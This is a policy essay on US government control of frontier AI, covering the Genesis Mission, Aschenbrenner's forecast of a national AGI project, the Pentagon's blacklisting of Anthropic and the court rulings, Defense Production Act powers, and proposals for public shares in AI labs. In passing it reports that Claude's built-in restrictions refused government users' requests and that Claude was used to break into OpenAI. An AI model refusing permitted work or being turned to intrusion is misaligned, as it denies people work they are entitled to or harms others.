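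The same month, the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, cited in Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission*. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Most of the others are short trials. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the first phase lasts nine months and that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about one project in ten to continue after it. Some scientists worry that nine months is too short for basic research. By October the number of projects had reached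 297.

A project to build AGI would concentrate people and chips, whereas Genesis spreads them over 342 institutions. Its budget is also much smaller than such a project would need. The Department of Energy's call for proposals offered $293 million (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). If the winners spent it all renting chips at $2 an hour, they could perform about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of Grok 3's training run and under a thousandth of the run in Epoch's estimate. The whole $5 billion equals what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and the large cloud companies now invest as much in under three days.

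Genesis also relies on the private developers that a crash programme would absorb. Its researchers use AI models from industry partners. According to the Department of Energy (2026), companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million in computing, models, expertise and cash. A private company is leading the development of the programme's own model, Genesis-Science-1, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). The national laboratories contribute scientific material for its training. It will be trained to modernise old scientific code, manage simulations and analyse experiments. People must approve its decisions on safety, security and publication, and it will have no general access to the department's systems, according to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*. The department intends to publish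 the weights, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wants for AGI.

The term "superintelligence" can mislead because Aschenbrenner and American officials use it differently. Aschenbrenner means systems much smarter than people. Officials now describe the research as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", as in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department applies the term to grants for research tools and fellowships for students.

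A year after the order, Darío Gil, the programme's director, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also denied that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### How the forecast stands

Aschenbrenner's deadline, the end of 2028, is still two years away, and several of the events he expected to trigger the project have happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, led OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI staff signed a petition to slow the race. By September, security researchers had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic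 secrets, and the leaders of all the major AI companies were asking for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports these events and a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

The president was not persuaded. He called the campaign a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said it pleased only China. Aschenbrenner had expected alarm to spread from scientists and executives to officials, but in 2026 it reached the public and not the White House. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that governments are slow. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full programme began only in December 1941.

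His wording makes the forecast hard to judge. "Some form of government AGI project" could include a large defence contract, in which case the forecast is likely to be right but not very informative. The specific version, with merged companies, a secure site and trillions from Congress, is a much bolder claim, and nothing the government has done by December 2026 comes close to it.

### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

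The wartime programme had one goal, and everyone could tell when it had succeeded. An AGI programme would have no such clear endpoint, because researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, and a working system would lead to demands for a better one. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) expect AGI to be useful in countless fields and think a country will gain more by applying it widely than by having it first. A crash programme is well suited to developing AGI first but does little to help hospitals or small businesses use it.

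In 1942 there was no atomic bomb industry for the government to take over, and there were no customers. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private. The historian Adam Tooze thinks this difference is decisive. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Cancelling AI development would, which makes a government reluctant to slow the industry. It should also make a government careful about taking the industry over, because the lenders and shareholders who pay for the data centres are counting on sales.

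Secrecy would also be harder. Chessen and Martell argue that knowledge of how to build these systems has spread around the world since 2017 and can no longer be contained. They worry more about public trust. They blame the decline of American nuclear power partly on its association with the bomb, and expect a secret military project to do the same to AI. They would prefer a public, civilian programme like Apollo, with generous funding for safety research, education, energy and alternative technical approaches. But Apollo is an imperfect model too, because landing on the Moon was as definite a goal as building the bomb and also had no commercial market. Genesis already resembles their proposal in its openness and its spread across universities, but on a small fraction of the budget.

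Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, agrees that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, but finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that other people later use to harm millions. In both cases, she argues, one person holds too much responsibility. Aschenbrenner supports his case for a government chain of command by pointing to how well American institutions have kept control of nuclear weapons, but Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and that members of Congress have proposed limits on it. A state project would take the release decision away from several chief executives and, unless Congress added further checks, could give it to one president. Gibbons also points out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful,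 improvable tool to the public, so nuclear command offers few lessons about when to do so.

Military importance does not make a government takeover inevitable either. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, and in peacetime the American government mostly buys them like any other customer. It protects a bomber by guarding the blueprints and the last stages of production, and leaves the earlier stages to an open market. If AI is a general input of this kind, the Pentagon can rent ordinary models and keep its own data and applications secret. But AI may have a bottleneck that steel lacks. Building software around a model is fairly cheap, while training the best model takes an enormous data centre and produces a file of weights that a thief can copy. In that respect the weights are more like enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make. This argument for government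 control is weaker if others can train a similar model only months later.

Supporters of a crash programme can concede most of these differences and still have a case. Aschenbrenner's own model is closer to Boeing, which built the B-29 bomber in a programme that cost more than the atomic bomb and later used military technology in its 707 airliner. A defence programme and a commercial market can therefore coexist. It also matters little that private investors have outspent Apollo, because money was never the main thing the state had to offer. The state can vet staff, share intelligence about foreign spies, guard data centres and give them priority for power connections. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help, and the break-in at OpenAI makes this plausible.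 But the state could give most of this help to several companies as easily as to one. To justify a merger, supporters also have to show that separate companies would take dangerous risks to outpace each other, and that regulation would be too slow to stop them.

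## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the law of government control

A government that wanted to merge or run AI companies would need legal power over the ones that refused. American officials tested part of that power on Anthropic in 2026. They threatened to make the company supply its model, Claude, on the Pentagon's terms, but then shut it out of military work instead. Courts have ruled on the exclusion but not on compulsion, which officials only threatened.

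### From contract to blacklist

The Pentagon seemed content with Anthropic until the autumn of 2025. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal warfare with fully autonomous weapons.

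The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

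Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would end its work with the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to serve without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

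Hegseth based the supply-chain label on two separate laws. One is section 3252, a provision on military procurement. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a risk more broadly. Any challenge under the 2018 act goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Designation at issue | Result |
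|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Section 3252 | Temporary injunction for Anthropic |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | 2018 Act | Court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Section 3252 | Judgment for Anthropic |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 2018 Act | Court upholds the designation, 2–1 |

Lin's March injunction also blocked Trump's instruction to the other agencies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit sided with the military in April and agreed to hear the case quickly. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The trade news site MeriTalk explained that, for the time being, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts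 but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

### What the two courts decided

In her August judgment, Lin found that the government's whole justification for its three measures against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after it had already taken two of them. The government had also given up its main technical claim, that Anthropic kept back-door access to Claude once it was running on military systems. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She noted that Hegseth had been ready to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and that his department went on negotiating with it afterwards.

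Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the memorandum, said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. His statement was less defiant than it sounded, because Lin had no authority over the designation under the 2018 Act.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in September. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest account. The 2018 Act covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic argued that it has no kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.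 Michael had also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deceit and subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract, because the Act lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

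The courts disagree less about the law than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. They disagree about motive. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, while Lin thought it had acted over Anthropic's opinions. The contract dispute plausibly explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why agencies with no such dispute had to stop as well, or why contractors had to cut off unrelated business. Lin's explanation fits those wider measures better. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) by arguing that a supplier of critical AI cannot keep control over lawful military uses. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and objected to the punishment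 that came with the choice.

Both cases could go on for years. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the other case, Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's judgment (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

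Exclusion has proved a weak way to control a company with many other customers. In March Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but its revenue kept growing fast. Hegseth's original order to contractors, which Lin struck down, might have hurt the company far more.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Forcing Anthropic to cooperate would have given the Pentagon more than excluding it did. The day after Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein (2026) worked through the powers of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but he does not think the law entirely favours the company. Four of the Act's powers matter here.

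1. Priority orders. The president can make a company fill defence orders before any others. The government does this regularly, including for software.
2. Compelled contracts. The president can make any company he finds capable accept a contract and carry it out. Some agencies believe this extends to products the company doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, answers that Congress would have had to say so clearly.
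3. Allocation. The president can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the Korean War but has barely used the power since, so courts have said little about its limits.
4. Information gathering. The government can require companies to report on their work. President Biden used this power for his rules on large training runs.

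Rozenshtein mostly discusses the compulsory powers together, but the table lists them separately and shows how each would apply to three things the Pentagon might demand.

| Power | Faster access to Claude | Claude without usage limits | A retrained Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Firm: this is the power's normal use | Arguable: a company may normally refuse a buyer who rejects its usual terms | Weak: a company may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply |
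| Compelled contracts | Fairly strong, since Anthropic already sells this service | Contested: are the limits part of the product? | Weak: the Act doesn't clearly cover new products |
| Allocation | Fairly strong, but hardly needed | The government's best argument, because it can set conditions | Weak, though the Act counts some technology development as a "service" |
| Information gathering | No help | No help | Could obtain training and test records, not a new model |

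The two rights of refusal in the first row come from a regulation, and the Commerce Department can override them. Even so, only the demand for faster access has a firm legal basis, and the Pentagon did not lack access.

The dispute was about usage limits. The government could argue that Claude without them is the same model with the same weights under a different contract. Anthropic could argue that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Lin found that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude are only contractual, and that Anthropic can neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military uses Claude. This finding helped Anthropic show that it could not sabotage military systems, but it also helps the government argue that removing the limits would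 leave the product unchanged.

However, removing the limits from the contract might not be enough. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If the model itself refused a task, the Pentagon would need Anthropic to retrain it. Legally, that is the Pentagon's weakest demand, while its demand to remove the contract limits is arguable.

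A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts are also wary of officials who find vast powers in vague laws, and the Supreme Court had recently used that principle against Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The Pentagon would start from a better position because the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law, but judges might still object to making a company build something contrary to its own product. Forced retraining also raises a free-speech problem if training a model is an editorial choice, because it would make a company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether training is an editorial choice.

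A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, since refusal is a crime, and within days ask a judge to suspend the order. It could also do the work badly, since it would be hard to prove that reluctant researchers could have trained a better model.

For a single national project, the allocation power matters more than any of these demands. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president could use it to send all the scarce chips to one developer. This avoids the argument about new products, because the chips already exist and the power was meant for rationing. A court would still have to accept that Congress meant to let a president close down the rest of an industry this way. The Korean War controls divided metal between military and civilian factories, which is much milder than giving everything to one of them.

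The Defense Production Act was due to lapse at the end of September 2026 but is evidently still in use. On 22 October Trump invoked it to expand oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). He used its powers to buy and finance rather than its powers to compel, though an extension would normally cover both. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. That habit is some reason to doubt that presidents will not use it on AI.

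### Seizing a company

None of these powers transfers ownership. The original Act also let the president requisition equipment and materials, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would need either a new law or a claim to inherent power under the Constitution.

The Supreme Court rejected such a claim, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, arguing that the army needed steel and that he could act as commander-in-chief. The Court ruled that he could not, because no law authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since become the usual test. He wrote that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's approval, weakest when acting against its will, and in a "zone of twilight"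 when Congress has been silent. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and declined.

The courts would probably block a presidential order to seize an AI company, as the Supreme Court did with the steel mills in *Youngstown*. Congress has given the president detailed powers over defence suppliers and let the power to requisition lapse, so a judge could easily conclude that Congress didn't want him to have that power. Some judges might allow a seizure in a graver emergency than a steel strike, but *Youngstown* was itself a wartime case. The decision wouldn't prevent a seizure that Congress had authorised by law.

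The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for a government taking, whether or not Congress authorises it. At the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic hoped to be worth, 51 per cent of the company would cost $714 billion, almost as much as three years of a crash programme at the Apollo rate. That stake would carry only about a quarter of the votes, too few for control, because a special share that a company belonging to the founders will own carries 50.1 per cent. Another special share, for a trust, carries the right to appoint most of the board.

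Porcaro therefore suggests taking only those two shares, which have no claim on the company's value. American courts generally base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and ordinary shareholders would keep everything they had. They might find it hard to complain about the change of control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its public purpose ahead of profit, and the company warns in its prospectus that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests. The same approach might work at other AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, the controlling non-profit owns 26 per cent of the shares but appoints the entire board.

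Porcaro concedes that compensation would not be zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something. Besides the lawsuits and departures, he expects markets to react and thinks courts might distrust such a new method. He also accepts that the president might need Congress, and that a seizure may be unlikely any time soon.

He concedes that the ordinary shareholders would have a better case if the government shut the company down than if it ran the business much as before, which weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. A crash programme would fall somewhere between the two. It would take chips away from paying customers and might keep the best models secret. Each of those steps would reduce the value of the ordinary shares and strengthen the claim that the government had in effect taken them too. The discount therefore looks most secure for a government that changes very little, but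 such a government would have little reason to seize the company. Investors' agreement to be governed by a trust with a stated purpose also does not obviously extend to control by the Pentagon.

Voluntary sales of shares to the government would avoid these difficulties, but a small stake gives it far less control.

### What a seizure would obtain

A government that took over Anthropic would get the model weights, the code, the records of past experiments and the chip rental contracts, but it couldn't make the researchers stay. Truman had a similar problem with the steelworkers, who kept working while the government held the mills but went on strike when the Court returned the mills to their owners.

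The argument that control of Anthropic would be worth little if its researchers left rests on tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully put into words. A researcher may recognise early on that a training run is going wrong, or know which promising idea failed last year and why. If much of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge of this kind, its files would be less useful than they seem. Spending patterns give the argument some support. Most research computing goes on work other than final training runs, and much of that work is experiments, whose lessons are partly in the records and partly in people's heads.

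A few competent engineers could keep the finished model running for the military, and if the government wanted only that, losing the leading researchers would hardly matter at first. The loss would matter soon afterwards, because open-weight models are only about three months behind. If a seized Anthropic stopped improving its models, anyone could download something as good as its public ones by about the spring, though its unreleased models might keep a lead for longer.

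Losing Anthropic's staff probably wouldn't stop the work completely. Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier without Anthropic's staff or files, so a capable new team that had the files should manage at least as well. But the Chinese companies have strong researchers, and their example is better evidence that a team can follow the frontier than that it can lead. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for a government that wants to be first, but only a modest one if it wants a good model under its own control.

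How many people would leave is harder to judge. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of documents shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which suggests that some of the obvious replacements for Anthropic's staff would be reluctant to take the job. But signing a brief is a much smaller step than resigning, and employees who own ordinary shares would have a financial reason to keep the company going. The most important factor would be where else they could work. If the government seized only Anthropic, its researchers could move to a competitor in the same city, and California law does not let employers forbid it. If the government merged all the leading companies, researchers who quit would have to leave the country or give up frontier work. A full merger would therefore keep more of the staff than a single seizure, but some would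 stay only because they had no good alternative.

### Influence without an order

The government has had more success by asking companies to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a 30-day channel for early access to new models. Because the channel is voluntary, companies have nothing to challenge in court.

Officials also seem to make requests that they don't publish. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a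 lesser extent Google had told the government that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was going much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused.

The two companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them promptly and consulted officials closely about what to disclose. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not say that they had paused, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three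 days later the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Close consultation is therefore well established, but the request to pause rests on unnamed sources, and the NSA's denial counts against it.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was working closely with a company that the department had formally labelled a risk. Anthropic had refused to allow two military uses of Claude, but it had no objection to telling the government about a danger and keeping the details secret. Its cooperation over cryptography is poor evidence that it would agree to a merger, or that a company would accept requests that go strongly against its interests.

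Such requests also carry some pressure. Baker, quoted by Rozenshtein, observes that the government can sometimes get results just by having a power it might use. By February OpenAI, Google and xAI had seen what Hegseth was prepared to threaten. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but he names no models and no legal basis, so the claim is hard to check. If he is right, the government already has some say over what the leading companies release, without having bought a share or issued a public order. Anthropic could challenge its blacklisting in court and make the Pentagon produce its four-page memorandum, but a judge has nothing to review when a company quietly withdraws a model at the NSA's request.

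## Government shares in AI companies

Courts might stop a president from seizing an AI company, but they are much less likely to intervene when a company gives the government shares voluntarily. In 2026 President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman both raised the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make such stakes compulsory and far larger.

### The proposals of 2026

On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called the idea "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he said the stakes would make the public rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He didn't explain how the plan would work, and Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no clear legal mechanism for it.

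In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. The Decoder described the talks as "conceptual", and the two sides had set no terms, so it is unclear whether the shares would carry voting rights.

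Payouts to households would be small. If a fund held 5 per cent of OpenAI and 5 per cent of Anthropic, with Anthropic valued at the $1.4 trillion it hoped to be worth, and the fund paid out 5 per cent of its own value each year, each American would get about $17 a year.

Investors suspected another motive for the offer. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The White House had delayed GPT-5.6 a few days earlier and was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. The delay can't have prompted the idea, which Altman first raised in 2025, but it gave OpenAI a good reason to want the government's favour.

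Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. The text, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, imposes a tax that companies pay in shares:

1. It applies to any company that takes more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics or AI models. A model counts if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's.
2. A company with other lines of business must separate them from its AI business.
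3. The AI company issues new shares until the Treasury holds half of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the Treasury.
4. A commission of seven, whom the president appoints from lists supplied by congressional leaders, votes the shares and fills as many board seats as they allow.
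5. Congress may spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care.

Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Raising money would therefore require issuing about twice as many new shares, further diluting the existing private owners. This is a serious concern for developers that depend on outside capital.

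*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the first payment could exceed $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but it's unclear where the cash would come from. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the fund is not supposed to sell its shares. The payments would have to come from dividends, which companies pay to all their shareholders. For the fund to receive 5 per cent of the value of its half of Anthropic, the company would have to pay out $70 billion a year, slightly more than its entire revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nvidia and other profitable companies that the bill covers could make up some of the difference.

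The bill was sent to the Senate Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it and had moved no further by August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill and either win Trump's support or find two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Trump was still talking about government stakes in October, but he has not endorsed a stake close to half.

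### The Intel and U.S. Steel deals

The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, explains the legal basis for the best-known stakes.

The US government acquired 9.9 per cent of Intel in August 2025. Congress had passed the CHIPS Act to subsidise domestic chip factories, and the Biden administration had awarded Intel nearly $8 billion under it. Intel then fell behind on its factories. Instead of trying to recover the money, the Commerce Department paid the rest of the award early and released Intel from many of its obligations in return for shares. The Act neither authorises nor forbids such a deal. Harrell thinks it probably complies with the Act's text but goes against its purpose, because Congress wanted factories and the government got shares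 instead. The investment has done very well so far, with Intel's shares up nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, though other chipmakers' shares had risen too.

The government wanted control rather than profit from U.S. Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel set out to buy the company, officials used section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets them attach conditions to foreign takeovers that threaten national security. They obtained a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions. The government now has a permanent say over any attempt to move the company's legal home abroad, cut its planned investment or relocate jobs.

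Neither law is a good fit for an AI developer. The CHIPS Act pays for factories, and section 721 applies only when there is a foreign buyer. Axios therefore expects a deal with the AI companies to need an act of Congress. The administration might try without one, because a federal investment agency, the Development Finance Corporation, is allowed to buy or "otherwise acquire" minority stakes. Harrell thinks this wording arguably lets the agency accept shares that a company gives up in an agreement with another part of government. Paying dividends to households would still require Congress.

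A 50 per cent stake would be much harder to take without legislation. A 1945 law forbids agencies to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" unless Congress specifically approves. The government can argue that Intel remains an ordinary company, but that argument would be weak for a company in which it held half the votes and board seats.

Consent also makes a legal challenge unlikely. A company that has agreed to hand over shares won't usually sue, and Harrell expects competitors or diluted shareholders to face procedural obstacles if they do. But the agreement may not be entirely voluntary if the same government is deciding whether the company can release its next model.

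### What a stake would give the government

A share gives its holder a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote, but not ownership of the model weights, which belong to the company. The table compares three kinds of stake. The entries for the golden share assume terms like U.S. Steel's, adapted to AI.

| | 5% without votes | 50% with votes, as in Sanders's bill | Golden share with a veto |
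|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 5% of any the company pays | Half | Little or nothing |
| Votes | None | Half of every class | Only on listed decisions |
| Board seats | None | About half | None, unless the terms include one |
| Stopping a release | No | Probably, through the board | Yes, if releases are on the list |
| Ordering a release or a military use | No | Only with some support from other owners | No |
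| Access to weights | No | If the board agrees | Only if the terms include it |

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority but couldn't pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. In practice many small shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually win. The bill also covers special classes of shares, so the founders' company, which is due to hold 50.1 per cent of Anthropic's votes, would hold about 25 per cent instead.

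Neither a golden share nor a passive 5 per cent stake would have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon wanted the company to permit something and a golden share's veto can only block decisions. A golden share would help a government stop a developer from moving its weights abroad, selling itself to a foreign buyer or releasing a dangerous model. The government restricted access to Fable 5 in 2026 without owning any shares, but a written veto would be clearer than an informal request and harder for a later administration to neglect.

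### Arguments over public ownership

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI's wealth should benefit humanity because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. This is a reasonable case for some public payment, but it doesn't explain why the right share is half, or why only Americans should receive dividends from books and code that people wrote all over the world. Sanders also argues that the public should be able to slow AI down, and for that purpose votes matter more than dividends.

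The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go further and pay the owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" between the people and a few untrustworthy executives. He notes that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and finds it intolerable that people who believe this keep building it privately. He would use the Defense Production Act, but that law no longer allows requisitions, and the Constitution requires compensation. Ackerman also objects to AI's growing place in what he calls the Security State, yet the Act would put the companies under the president, who commands that state.

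Adam Thierer opposes every version of government shareholding in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats equity stakes as "soft" nationalisation and argues that officials with a share in the industry would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He thinks competition shows which ideas work, and that broad taxes and general rules can deal with the harms. This is a strong argument against the Sanders bill, which would put government directors on every board. It is weaker against a non-voting 5 per cent stake in each leading developer, because officials would have few choices left once they had decided which companies to include.

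Dario Amodei takes a middle position. In September he said he was "uncomfortable" with private companies building AI, but he preferred joint governance to government control alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior", a phrase the Sanders bill quotes. Amodei's position is hard to assess without details, because joint governance could mean anything from a golden share to an advisory board.

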